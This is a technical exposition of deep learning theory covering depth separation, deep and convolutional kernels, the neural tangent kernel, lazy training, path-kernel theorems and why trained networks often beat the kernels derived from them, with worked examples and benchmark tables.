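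In experiments, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained networks on 50,000 points from a two-dimensional fractal with five levels. When the negative examples came equally from every level, a wide five-layer network made almost no errors, and deeper networks did better than shallower ones. Accuracy fell sharply as more of the negative examples came from the finest level. Depth helped when a shallow network could already do better than chance. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that gradient-based training of a deep network fails on any problem where shallow networks do no better than chance.

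Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) proved part of the conjecture in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*. They considered a version of Telgarsky's function that labels a number by its n-th binary digit. Gradient descent from a standard random start cannot learn this function in a reasonable number of steps, even in a network deep enough to represent it exactly.

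They also proved a direct link to kernels for statistical-query algorithms, which use approximate averages over the data instead of individual examples. Almost all standard learning algorithms can work this way. Such an algorithm can efficiently do slightly better than chance on a family of functions if and only if some kernel with a manageable number of features can approximate every function in the family slightly better than chance.

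This is weaker than it may sound, because the kernel can be specific to the family and may do only slightly better than chance. It might classify 51% of examples correctly on a problem where a network reaches 99%. The result for gradient descent assumes exact gradients and a fixed number of inputs, and training on small random batches is in theory much more powerful. The result also does not cover Eldan and Shamir's function, which shallow networks can apparently approximate slightly better than chance. In 2021, it was still unknown whether deeper networks can learn that function accurately. Even so, the most extreme depth separations do not explain the success of deep learning, because gradient descent cannot learn the functions involved.

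### Kernels with many layers

LeCun's statement that kernel machines are shallow describes the Gaussian kernel, but it is not true of kernels in general. In 2009 Youngmin Cho and Lawrence Saul built kernels that imitate a deep network. They started from a hidden layer with random weights and let its width go to infinity. The inner product of two inputs' hidden layers then stops depending on the particular random draw, as *To go deep or wide in learning?* (2014) explains, and settles at a value that a formula gives directly. These functions are called arc-cosine kernels. For ReLU units and inputs of length 1, the formula is

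κ(u) = (1/π)(u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²))

where u is the inner product of the two inputs. Since κ(1) = 1, the new feature vectors also have length 1, and one can apply κ again to imitate a second random layer. Two inputs at right angles start with a similarity of 0. One layer raises it to 0.32, a second to 0.49 and a third to 0.60.

Bietti and Bach (2020) investigated whether the extra layers enlarge the set of functions such a kernel can express, in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*. On a sphere, any function is a sum of waves of different frequencies. The kernel assigns each frequency a positive eigenvalue, and the squared RKHS norm is the sum, over all waves, of the wave's squared size divided by its eigenvalue. How fast the eigenvalues fall as frequency rises therefore determines how jagged a function in the RKHS can be.

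For fully connected ReLU networks, the rate at which the kernel's eigenvalues fall does not depend on depth. With d inputs, the eigenvalue at frequency f falls as 1/fᵈ⁺² for the kernel of random layers and as 1/fᵈ for the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes the training of very wide networks. Kernels whose eigenvalues fall at the same rate have the same RKHS. A kernel with only one hidden layer leaves out half of the high frequencies, but a small change to its formula restores them.

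The reason is how the kernel behaves when two inputs are almost identical. When u = 1 − t and t is small, κ(u) is approximately 1 − t + c·t√t, where c is a constant. The t√t term makes the kernel slightly rough at t = 0, and this roughness determines how fast the eigenvalues fall. Applying κ a second time gives approximately 1 − t + 2c·t√t, so the extra layer doubles the coefficient but leaves the power of t unchanged.

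Bietti and Bach also tested the kernels on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, with 50,000 training images. The table shows the percentage of test images that each kernel classified correctly. The layer counts include the output layer.

| Layers | MNIST, random layers | MNIST, NTK | Fashion, random layers | Fashion, NTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.60 | 98.49 | 90.75 | 90.65 |
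| 3 | 98.67 | 98.53 | 90.87 | 90.62 |
| 4 | 98.66 | 98.49 | 90.89 | 90.55 |
| 5 | 98.65 | 98.46 | 90.88 | 90.50 |

No column varies by more than 0.15 percentage points. The Laplace kernel, exp(−c‖x − x′‖), has no layers, yet on the sphere it has the same RKHS as the deep NTK. It reached 98.39% on MNIST and 90.38% on Fashion-MNIST.

The effect of depth depends on the activation function. With step functions, which output only 0 or 1, each extra layer makes the random-layer kernel rougher and its RKHS larger. But a step function is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent could not train the hidden layers of the corresponding network.

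Bietti and Bach's theorem applies to kernels, whose features stay fixed, so depth may still help a fully connected network whose features change during training. Bietti and Bach concluded that the kernel regime is a poor guide to why depth helps such networks.

### Convolutional kernels

Depth does matter for kernels that build in the layout of an image. Mairal and colleagues introduced one such design, convolutional kernel networks, in 2014. The first layer cuts the image into small overlapping patches, compares patches with a simple kernel, and pools the results. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's output.

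The original work approximated these kernels to save time. Bietti (2021), in *Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models*, computed them exactly and tested them on CIFAR-10. The first four kernels in the table have two layers, with an exponential kernel in the first, and differ only in the second-layer kernel. When the second-layer kernel is linear, the model is similar to one with a single layer.

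| Kernel | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two layers, second one linear | 80.9% |
| Two layers, second one polynomial of degree 2 | 86.9% |
| Two layers, second one polynomial of degree 3 | 87.7% |
| Two layers, second one exponential | 87.9% |
| Two layers, both exponential, larger patches in the second | 88.3% |
| Three layers, all exponential | 88.2% |
| Myrtle kernel, ten layers | 88.2% |

A nonlinear second layer removes about a third of the errors, but the kernels with three and ten layers do no better than the best two-layer kernel.

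Bietti explains the improvement by identifying the functions each kernel can express. With one layer, every function in the RKHS is a sum of terms that each depend on a single patch. Such a function can add up evidence from an eye and an ear, but it cannot give extra weight when both appear together. A second layer of degree 2 adds terms that depend on pairs of patches, and degree 3 adds triples. In 2007, Bengio and LeCun knew of no efficient kernel for this kind of combination.

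Pooling determines how much the positions of the patches matter. Pooling in the first layer favours functions that change little when the distance between two patches changes slightly, and pooling in the second layer favours those that change little when both patches move together. Without pooling, a kernel trained on 10,000 images classified fewer than 40% of the test images correctly, compared with about 80% for similar kernels with pooling. The kernel without pooling can express a larger set of functions, but it needs more examples to find a good one.

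## When is a neural network equivalent to a kernel method?

The arc-cosine, Myrtle and neural tangent kernels all come from networks with infinitely wide layers. A wide network with random weights is close to a Gaussian process, whose predictions depend only on a kernel. Training a wide network by gradient descent can amount to kernel regression, but only if the network's output has the right scale. A theorem from 2020 appears to go further, since it shows that every model trained by gradient descent can be written as a kernel machine, whatever its width.

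### Random networks as Gaussian processes

Consider a network with one hidden layer of m units:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ bⱼσ(aⱼ·x)

Suppose we draw every weight independently from a standard normal distribution and omit the biases. For any fixed input x, the output is then a sum of m independent random terms with the same distribution and mean zero. The factor 1/√m keeps the variance of this sum constant as m grows, so by the central limit theorem the sum approaches a normal distribution.

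The same argument applies to the outputs at several inputs together, which approach a joint normal distribution. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process. Its mean here is zero, so its covariance determines everything else about it:

E[f(x)f(x′)] = E[σ(a·x)σ(a·x′)]

Products of terms from different units average to zero, so only one unit appears on the right. This covariance is a kernel. For ReLU units and inputs of length 1, it equals half the arc-cosine formula κ(u). According to Quanta Magazine, Radford Neal discovered this limit in 1994. The limit appears in his 1996 book, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*.

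We can make predictions from the kernel alone, without building a network. For example, with ReLU units and two inputs of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart, each output has a variance of 0.5, and the covariance between them is 0.304. If the output at one input is 1, the expected output at the other is 0.304/0.5 = 0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.56. This amounts to keeping only the random networks that fit the data and averaging their predictions. With n training examples, the average is the prediction of kernel ridge regression as its penalty goes to zero.

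Jaehoon Lee et al. and Alexander Matthews et al. extended the result to deep networks in 2018. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) prove it one layer at a time. Suppose the inputs to the units of some layer are already independent Gaussian processes. The next layer adds up these units' outputs with new random weights. For fixed values of the units, each sum is normal, and its covariance is an average over the units. In a narrow layer, that average is random, and all the sums in the next layer share it, so they are not quite independent. In an infinitely wide layer, the law of large numbers fixes the average at its expected value, so the next layer also consists of independent Gaussian processes. For ReLU units, each layer applies the arc-cosine formula once more, up to a constant factor.

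The resulting kernel does not depend on the labels, and Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lecture notes* that the same is true of the network's internal representations in this limit. MacKay's 1998 worry that a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel only smooths the data therefore also applies to this kind of infinite network.

### Gradient descent as kernel regression

In practice, people train networks by gradient descent instead of averaging random networks that fit the data. Jacot and colleagues introduced the kernel that describes this training, the neural tangent kernel (NTK).

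To derive it, let θ stand for all the weights and θ₀ for their initial values. As long as the weights stay close to θ₀,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists the slope of the output with respect to each weight. The right-hand side is a linear model whose feature vector is this gradient, although it is still a nonlinear function of x. The inner product of two such feature vectors is the NTK:

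Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

Two inputs have a large positive kernel value if a small change to the weights that strongly raises the network's output for one input also tends to raise its output for the other.

Now suppose we train the original network, without the approximation, on the loss ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². With very small steps, gradient descent becomes a continuous process called gradient flow, in which the weights change at the rate −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇f(xᵢ). By the chain rule, the output at any input x then changes at the rate

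df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Θₜ(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

where Θₜ is the tangent kernel at the current weights. If the prediction for a training example is too low, it pulls up the predictions for inputs with positive kernel values. This equation is exact for any differentiable network, wide or narrow. It does not yet describe a kernel method, because the kernel changes whenever the weights do.

Width matters because it determines how far the weights have to move. In the network above, the slope of the output with respect to each weight is about 1/√m. If the weights of all m units shift by δ in directions that push the output the same way, the output changes by about m × δ/√m, or √m·δ. To change the output by about 1, each weight therefore needs to move by only about 1/√m. With 10,000 hidden units, that is a shift of about 0.01 in weights that start around 1 in size.

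The tangent kernel is an average over the units, so it also changes by only about 1/√m. This holds even for ReLUs, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1, because a unit's slope can switch only if its input was already within about 1/√m of zero, and few units are that close.

Jacot and colleagues prove that, for fully connected networks of any depth, the tangent kernel approaches a fixed formula as the layers widen, and that in this limit it stays constant during training. They assume a smooth activation function and let the layers become infinitely wide one after another, though they expect that neither assumption is essential. The limiting kernel depends on the network's depth, its activation function and the variance of its initial weights, but not on the training data.

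With a constant kernel, we can solve the equation for training. Let u be the list of current predictions on the training examples, u₀ its initial value and K the kernel matrix. Then

u − y = e^(−Kt)(u₀ − y)

If all the eigenvalues of K are positive, the training errors shrink to zero. The loss is still not convex in the weights, but gradient descent can no longer get stuck in a poor local minimum. Simon Du's group and others published similar convergence results around the same time.

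Once training has converged, the prediction for a new input is

f(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y + [f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹u₀]

where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training examples, and f₀ is the initial network. The first term is kernel ridge regression as the penalty goes to zero. The bracket is left over from the random initial function. It equals zero at every training example, but usually not elsewhere. It averages to zero over many random starts, so a single wide network equals kernel regression plus some random variation. We can remove the variation by making the network's output zero at the start, for instance by giving each hidden unit a twin with the same incoming weights and the opposite output weight.

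The solution also describes the order in which a wide network learns. The error along each eigenvector of the kernel matrix shrinks exponentially, at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. For 512 handwritten digits from MNIST, Jacot and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue was about 42 times the second largest. Its eigenvector was nearly constant, so the network would correct its average prediction long before it learned finer distinctions. Stopping training early leaves out the slowest directions, which often contain the most noise.

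### The kernel of a two-layer ReLU network

For one hidden layer of ReLU units, we can work out the kernel directly. The slope of the output with respect to an output weight bⱼ is max(aⱼ·x, 0)/√m. With respect to the hidden-layer weights aⱼ, it is bⱼx/√m if the unit is active, meaning that aⱼ·x is positive, and zero otherwise. Multiplying the slopes at two inputs and adding up over all the units gives one term for each layer. For standard normal weights and inputs of length 1 at an angle φ, the terms approach the following values as m grows:

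- hidden-layer weights: cos φ × (π − φ)/2π
- output weights: (sin φ + (π − φ) cos φ)/2π

In the hidden-layer term, cos φ is the inner product of the inputs, and (π − φ)/2π is the probability that a random unit is active for both. The output-weight term equals the Gaussian process kernel. These formulas are a special case of those for two-layer networks in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018).

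| Angle between inputs | Hidden-layer weights | Output weights | NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 60° | 0.167 | 0.304 | 0.471 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we train such a network, starting from an output of zero, on a single example whose answer is 1, it will predict 0.47 at an input 60 degrees away. The Gaussian process predicted 0.61 because its kernel lacks the hidden-layer term, which falls off faster as the angle grows.

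The same kernel solves XOR. If we scale the four corners to length 1, neighbouring corners are 90 degrees apart and opposite corners 180 degrees apart. Opposite corners have the same label and a kernel value of zero, while each of the two neighbours has the other label and a kernel value of 0.159. The list of labels y is therefore an eigenvector of the kernel matrix, with eigenvalue 1 − 2 × 0.159 = 0.68. All four errors shrink together as e^(−0.68t), and the trained network computes

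f(x) = 1.47 Σᵢ yᵢΘ(x, xᵢ)

The network learns XOR although its hidden units barely change during training. With enough random units, the initial features are already sufficient to represent XOR, just as the polynomial kernel already included the product x₁x₂.

For deeper networks, Jacot and colleagues build the kernel layer by layer. Each new layer multiplies the previous tangent kernel by the expected product of the activation function's slopes at the two inputs, then adds the Gaussian process kernel for that layer. The added term comes from training the last layer, and the product comes from training the earlier ones. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Foundations of Machine Learning*, used the resulting formula without a network to fill in missing parts of images and for virtual drug screening.

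Jacot and colleagues also checked how well networks of finite width match the theory. They trained four-layer networks for 200 steps and compared the tangent kernel before and after. The kernel grew noticeably in networks with 500 units per layer but stayed almost fixed in those with 10,000. They also trained networks on four points of a circle, and even with 50 units per layer, the spread of the trained networks' outputs was close to the theoretical one. But fitting four points on a circle is an easy problem, so this match is weak evidence about large image datasets.

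### Output scale and lazy training

Chizat and colleagues show that networks turn into kernel methods because of the scale of their output. Width has this effect only through the factor 1/√m.

We can see this in a model with just two weights, u₁ and u₂:

f(x) = (α/2)[(u₁² − 1)x₁ + (u₂² − 1)x₂]

The model f(x) = (α/2)[(u₁² − 1)x₁ + (u₂² − 1)x₂] has two weights, u₁ and u₂, and a constant α that sets the output scale. Both weights start at 1, so the initial output is zero. The tangent kernel is α²(u₁²x₁x₁′ + u₂²x₂x₂′), which initially weights both coordinates equally. Training the model to output 4 at (1, 0) and 0 at (0, 1) leaves u₂ at 1 and raises u₁² to 1 + 8/α. With α = 1, u₁² grows from 1 to 9, so the trained kernel gives the first coordinate nine times as much weight as the second. With α = 100, u₁² grows only to 1.08, so the kernel hardly changes.

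A large output scale lets a model fit its labels while its weights barely move. Chizat and colleagues call this lazy training, and others call it the kernel regime. Every model behaves like its linear approximation for the first few steps of gradient descent. In lazy training, it continues to do so until the end. For squared error, they show that training is lazy if

(distance from the initial output to the target) × curvature / slope²

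is much smaller than 1. The slope and curvature here describe how the output responds to the weights. Multiplying the output by α multiplies both of them by α, so the ratio falls as 1/α, provided that the initial output stays small. The same thing happens if we make the initial weights of a ReLU network large enough while keeping its initial output bounded.

For a two-layer network of width m, the ratio is at most about 1/√m + 1/(m·s), where s is the factor in front of the sum over units. With the usual s = 1/√m, both terms vanish as the network widens, and training becomes lazy. With the mean-field scaling, s = 1/m, the second term stays at 1 at any width. Each unit then contributes so little to the output that its weights must move a substantial distance. The gradients are also smaller, so the learning rate has to grow with m.

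To compare the two scalings, Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 100-dimensional inputs to imitate a small network with three hidden units. Wide networks had high test error with the factor 1/√m, but close to zero with 1/m. In a two-dimensional version that they could plot, the hidden units of a non-lazy network turned towards the directions of the small network's three units. Those of a lazy network barely moved, even though both networks fitted the training data. Making a standard image network lazy also reduced its accuracy.

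Deep networks are harder to rescale because signals and gradients must pass through many layers without vanishing or exploding. Chizat and colleagues note that the standard way of setting the initial weights prevents both problems but also makes a network lazy as all its layers widen. Greg Yang and Edward Hu's maximal update parametrisation (µP) uses initial scales and learning rates that prevent the same problems while letting every layer's features change substantially, even at infinite width. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, describe both µP and the mean-field scaling as supporting stable feature learning at infinite width.

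Bhandarkar and Hanin also calculate what a single step of gradient descent does to such a network. They use layers without an activation function, which makes an exact formula possible. At the start, the inner products of each layer's features equal those of the raw inputs, up to a constant factor. Write K for the matrix of these values over the n training examples. After one step with learning rate η, the matrix for layer ℓ becomes

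K + (η²dₗ/n²) K y yᵀ K

where dₗ = ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6. The labels y now appear in the kernel. If the training inputs are at right angles to one another and have the same length, the added term is positive for pairs of examples whose labels have the same sign and negative for the others. The step therefore makes examples with similar labels more similar to each other. Since dₗ is 1 for the first layer, 5 for the second and 14 for the third, the effect is larger in later layers.

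An infinitely wide network can therefore be a kernel method or a feature learner, depending on its scaling. The number of training examples matters too. Helias and colleagues associate lazy learning with networks with many units but limited data. When the width and the number of examples grow in proportion, the features start to depend on the labels, even in the Bayesian setting that otherwise gives a Gaussian process. A layer wide enough for the kernel description to hold with a hundred examples may therefore be too narrow with a million.

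### Is every trained network a kernel machine?

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, makes a much broader claim, which does not require a wide network or a particular output scale. The proof starts from the equation for how outputs change during training. For a general loss, it is

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ gᵢ(t)Θₜ(x, xᵢ)

where gᵢ(t) is the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output on example i. Adding up the changes over the whole of training gives

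f(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ gᵢ(t)Θₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

Domingos defines the path kernel as the sum of the tangent kernels along the way, P(x, x′) = ∫ Θₜ(x, x′) dt. Multiplying and dividing each term by P(x, xᵢ) turns the result into

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ(x)P(x, xᵢ) + f₀(x), with aᵢ(x) = −∫ gᵢ(t)Θₜ(x, xᵢ) dt / P(x, xᵢ)

This looks like the formula for a kernel method, and it is exact for infinitely small steps wherever P(x, xᵢ) is not zero. But the coefficient aᵢ depends on the new input x, which a kernel method does not allow. Domingos acknowledges this in a remark after the proof.

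The difference matters because coefficients that vary with x can produce any function. Let g be any function and k a Gaussian kernel, which is never zero. If a₁(x) = g(x)/k(x, x₁) and all the other coefficients are zero, the weighted sum of kernel values equals g(x) everywhere, even if g has nothing to do with the training data. Domingos's coefficients are more specific because they come from the training run, but the form of the equation alone does not restrict what a network can compute. In the kernel regime, the tangent kernel is constant, so it cancels out of aᵢ(x) and the coefficients do not depend on x.

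A second weakness is that the path kernel depends on the labels. In the two-weight model with α = 1, swapping the two labels makes the tangent kernel grow in the second coordinate instead of the first. The path kernel adds up these tangent kernels, so it changes in the same way. Two networks with the same architecture, initial weights and training inputs can therefore have different path kernels. Calculating the path kernel requires the whole training run, so nobody can use it in place of training.

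The standard theory of kernel methods also becomes harder to apply, because its error guarantees assume a kernel that does not depend on the labels used to fit the model. *On the optimization and generalization of overparameterized implicit neural networks* (2022) notes that the complexity of the functions a path kernel can produce is hard to compute, so the theorem doesn't lead directly to a guarantee. A related construction by Chen and colleagues is easier to analyse because it uses gradients of the loss instead of the output, which makes the coefficients constant. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) derives an error bound from this construction. However, the construction describes a network's loss on an example, which can't be calculated without the example's label.

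Domingos concludes that the theorem "casts doubt" on the idea that deep learning discovers new representations. On this view, the features are the gradients of a predefined function, and gradient descent only selects among them. The architecture determines which gradients are possible, but it also determines which hidden-layer features are possible, and people usually call it feature learning when training uses the labels to select among those.

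The theorem is still useful for describing how training examples influence a prediction. Each example's contribution depends on its loss derivative and on how similar its gradient is to that of the new input, and the formula includes both quantities throughout training.

### Exact path kernels

Domingos's title includes the word "approximately" because his theorem assumes infinitely small training steps. He expected it to be a good approximation in practice because learning rates are usually small. In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023), Bell, Geyer and colleagues found that real training steps can cause substantial errors, and derived a version of the theorem that doesn't assume infinitely small steps.

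Their method integrates the gradient for the new input along the straight line between the weights before and after each step, since this gradient changes along the line. The gradients for the training examples stay fixed at their values from the start of the step, because gradient descent used those values. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the result is exactly the change in the output. Adding up the steps gives an exact formula for the trained network, with coefficients that do not depend on the new input.

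In general, however, this formula contains a separate kernel machine for every training step. Bell and colleagues prove that these machines combine into a single one if the derivative of the loss stays constant during training. They keep it constant for classifiers by treating the logarithm of each predicted probability as the model's output. The usual cross-entropy loss is minus the log-probability of the correct class, so its derivative with respect to that output is always −1. They also initialize the last layer's weights to zero, so that the initial output is the same for every input.

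The new input and the training examples play different roles in the formula, but a kernel has to be symmetric. Bell and colleagues restore the symmetry by marking each point as training or test data and calculating its gradient accordingly. The same image can then have different kernel values depending on how it is marked, and the kernel's output may be discontinuous. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) drops the symmetry requirement. This avoids the discontinuity and extends the exact formula to more kinds of training, but the result is "no longer strictly a kernel".

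Bell and colleagues reproduced the outputs of a small ReLU network to within the computer's rounding error. To closely match the predictions of a convolutional network trained on MNIST, they had to evaluate the gradient for each test image at 200 points along every training step. With one point per step, as in the earlier approximation, the kernel's predictions differed visibly from the network's. The kernel was also unlike one a person would choose. In a problem with three clusters of points, its values did not simply fall as points moved apart, and in most directions they were higher far from the training data.

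*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends Domingos's formula to optimisers that people use in practice, including stochastic gradient descent and Adam, which keeps a running average of past gradients and rescales each weight's step. The extended formula describes the network's expected output over random batches, with an error proportional to the learning rate. Averaging past gradients lets an example's influence carry over to later steps, while the rescaling changes how the kernel compares gradients. The proof requires smooth functions, so it doesn't fully cover ReLU networks.

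Guo and colleagues also tracked the kernels of small networks during training. The kernels came to reflect the classes in the data, and their agreement with the labels increased. These networks had a path-kernel formula, but they were not in the kernel regime.

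## Why do trained networks often beat the kernels derived from them?

An ordinary network and the tangent kernel derived from it have the same architecture and can learn from the same data, but only the ordinary network can adapt its features to the labels. Comparing their accuracy is therefore a way to measure how much feature learning helps. Ordinary convolutional networks are usually more accurate on photographs, though the size of the gap depends on their depth and training. Kernels are sometimes more accurate when the dataset is small.

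### The gap on CIFAR-10

In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019), Arora, Du and colleagues worked out how to compute the NTK of a convolutional network exactly, even with pooling. Earlier researchers had thought this infeasible for a dataset as large as CIFAR-10. They then compared each kernel with a finite network of the same design. To keep the comparison fair, they used no altered copies of the images, no dropout and no weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The table gives each model's accuracy on the test images.

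| Layers | Kernel, no pooling | Network, no pooling | Kernel, pooling | Network, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64.5 | 60.0 | 70.5 | 63.8 |
| 4 | 65.5 | 60.2 | 75.9 | 80.9 |
| 6 | 66.0 | 64.1 | 76.7 | 83.8 |
| 11 | 65.9 | 69.5 | 77.4 | 82.9 |
| 21 | 64.1 | 75.6 | 77.1 | 83.3 |

The best kernel reached 77.4%, and the network with the same 11 layers reached 82.9%. With three layers, however, the kernels were more accurate. Some of that advantage comes from poor optimisation, since the three-layer network without pooling did not completely fit its training data. Without pooling, going from 3 to 21 layers raised the network's accuracy by almost 16 points but barely changed the kernel's. Extra layers evidently helped mainly when training could change their features.

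Better kernels soon followed. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) reached 89% by averaging features over neighbouring positions, adding mirrored images and putting a fixed layer of random image patches in front of the kernel. The Myrtle kernel reached 89.8% with mirrored images, and Adlam's team later raised this to 91.2% by adding more altered copies of the images. These kernels all beat the networks in the table, but networks had also improved, and the trained Myrtle network reached 96.0%.

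Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, ran a much larger set of comparisons. Kernels beat finite fully connected networks but lost to convolutional ones. Large learning rates and weight decay made finite networks behave less like their kernels. Adlam and colleagues list some of the CIFAR-10 results from that study for models trained with altered copies of the images:

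| Architecture | Kernel | Network, small learning rate | Network, large learning rate and weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 62.4% | 65.3% | 69.4% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 73.2% | 83.9% | 85.6% |
| Convolutional, pooling | 84.8% | 84.4% | 86.7% |

When the training data included altered copies of the images, even the fully connected network beat its kernel, so the kernels' general advantage over such networks depends on the training recipe. The bottom row shows almost no gap at a small learning rate. A larger learning rate and weight decay, which move a network away from the kernel regime, improved all three networks. The kernel figures come from averaging several predictors, each trained on a different set of altered images, because a single kernel matrix for all the copies would have been very large.

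Convolutional networks may gain more from finite width because they share weights across positions in an image. Without pooling, this sharing has no effect in the infinitely wide limit, because a network with separate weights at every position has the same kernel. Lee and colleagues likewise found that convolutional networks benefit from the way they handle shifted images only when the networks are narrow and far from the kernel regime. *Local Kernel Renormalization as a mechanism for feature learning* (2023) proposes a mechanism for networks with one hidden layer. Finite width multiplies the whole kernel of a fully connected network by a single number, which preserves relative similarities, but in a convolutional network it reweights the comparisons between individual patches, so the network can emphasise the parts of an image that help to predict the label.

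In 2020, Stanislav Fort and colleagues took the tangent kernel of image networks at various points in training and tested how well a model with that kernel fixed could learn. The kernel changed fastest at the very start, and within three or four passes through the data it was far better than the initial one. A model using a kernel taken between 15% and 45% of the way through training performed as well as the fully trained network. A fixed kernel can therefore be enough for most of the learning, if training on the labels has shaped it first.

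### Comparisons that kernels win

Kernel methods are easier to tune and give repeatable results, which should matter most when data is scarce. Later in 2019, Arora and co-authors tested NTKs on small datasets. On a standard collection of 90 classification tasks, an SVM with an NTK did better on average than the corresponding finite networks and than random forests, the previous favourite for such data. With between 10 and 640 training images from CIFAR-10, a convolutional NTK beat a 34-layer network by one to three percentage points.

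Adlam and colleagues found that kernels and networks also performed similarly on some larger datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training photographs in 200 categories, the Myrtle kernel classified 44.7% of the test images correctly. Two networks trained without altered copies of the images reached 43.1% and 45.4%. Another test used about 350,000 molecules, and the task was to predict which ones would be active in a range of biological assays. A kernel derived from a network for graphs had an average precision of 0.265, compared with 0.202 and 0.227 for two plain networks of a similar type. The best specialised network reached 0.301.

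Bietti also reports an exception on CIFAR-10, where the two-layer convolutional kernel reached 87.9% and a finite ReLU network of the same design reached about 83% at best. Bietti was not trying to find a good network, so a more thorough search might have narrowed the difference. Still, the result agrees with Arora's figures for three layers in showing that shallow convolutional networks often do no better than their kernels.

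### One relevant direction among a hundred

The main theoretical explanation for the gap concerns targets that depend on only a few directions in the input space. In 2019, Behrooz Ghorbani and colleagues proved that when inputs with d coordinates are spread evenly over a sphere, kernel ridge regression with a rotation-invariant kernel learns a target one polynomial degree at a time. With clearly more than dᵏ⁻¹ examples but clearly fewer than dᵏ, it learns the part of the target up to degree k − 1 and essentially nothing of the rest.

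*Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that helps to explain this. It approximates the kernel's eigenvalue for a polynomial feature as a constant for the feature's degree times the variance of the data along each direction the feature uses, raised to that direction's power in the feature. If the total variance is 1 and all d directions share it equally, every feature of degree k has an eigenvalue proportional to 1/dᵏ. Features with smaller eigenvalues take more examples to learn.

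For d = 100 and k = 3, the target is a cubic function of u·x, where u is one unknown direction, and we remove its linear part so that only degree 3 remains. The rule of thumb gives d³, or a million examples. A more careful count uses the 171,600 independent functions of degree 3 on this sphere. A kernel predictor is a weighted sum of n functions, one for each training example, and the labels affect only the weights. The n functions can therefore span at most n of the 171,600 dimensions. Even the best weights capture at most n/171,600 of the target's variance, averaged over all directions u, which is less than 6% with 10,000 examples.

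This bound holds for any kernel fixed in advance. A kernel designed around the correct u could do much better, but only by doing worse for other directions. A rotation-invariant kernel treats all directions alike, so it does no better for any one direction than it does on average.

A network has an easier problem if it can find u, which is only 100 numbers. Suppose half of the target's variance comes from a linear function of u·x and half from the cubic part. The average of yᵢxᵢ over the training examples points roughly along u. In a network whose initial output is close to zero, the first gradient step moves the weights of many hidden units along this average. If we scale the inputs so that each coordinate has variance 1, the average has a component of length 0.71 along u and a random error of length about √(d/n). With 10,000 examples the error is 0.1, so the estimated direction is about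 8 degrees from the true one. Once the direction is known, fitting a curve along it takes few further examples. A kernel method with the same 10,000 examples can learn the linear part but hardly any of the cubic part.

Without a linear part, the average of yᵢxᵢ contains no information about u, and the network has to learn from a much weaker signal. In 100 dimensions, a randomly chosen direction has an overlap of about 0.1 with u. For a degree-3 target, the gradient towards u is proportional to the square of that overlap, or about 0.01. Gérard Ben Arous and colleagues proved in 2021 that gradient descent using each example once, on a model with a single direction to learn, needs about dᵏ⁻¹ examples for k of 3 or more, ignoring logarithms. For this target, that is about 10,000 examples, compared with about 1,000,000 (d³) for the kernel, but it is still far more than the number of unknowns.

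These calculations assume that the inputs have no preferred direction and that the target has one. If the target were a generic cubic function of all 100 coordinates, any method would have to determine about 171,600 coefficients, so learning features would not give the same advantage.

### Sparse parity

Parity functions of a few bits are a similar example with a simple proof. Suppose each input has 50 bits, each equal to −1 or +1, and the label is the product of three of them. The learner isn't told which three, and there are 50 × 49 × 48/6 = 19,600 possibilities.

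If all inputs are equally likely, any two of these functions are orthogonal, meaning that their product averages to zero. For example, x₁x₂x₃ times x₁x₄x₅ equals x₂x₃x₄x₅, which is +1 as often as −1. A set of N fixed features spans at most N dimensions, so averaged over the 19,600 parities it can capture at most N/19,600 of the label's variance. Capturing half takes at least 9,800 features. A kernel method with N training examples has the same limit, since each example contributes one function.

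Identifying the right parity takes far less information. A wrong parity agrees with the label on a random example half the time, so its chance of matching the labels on 30 random examples is about one in a billion. Checking all 19,600 candidates against 30 examples would therefore almost certainly leave only the correct one.

Gradient descent can't make such a direct search, and orthogonality limits it as well. For each weight, the label-dependent part of the gradient is the correlation between the parity and the slope of the network's output with respect to that weight. At the start of training, the slope doesn't depend on the labels, so its squared correlation with a three-bit parity, relative to its own size, is at most 1/19,600 on average. The typical signal is therefore less than 1% of the slope's size, and detecting it above the sampling noise takes thousands of examples.

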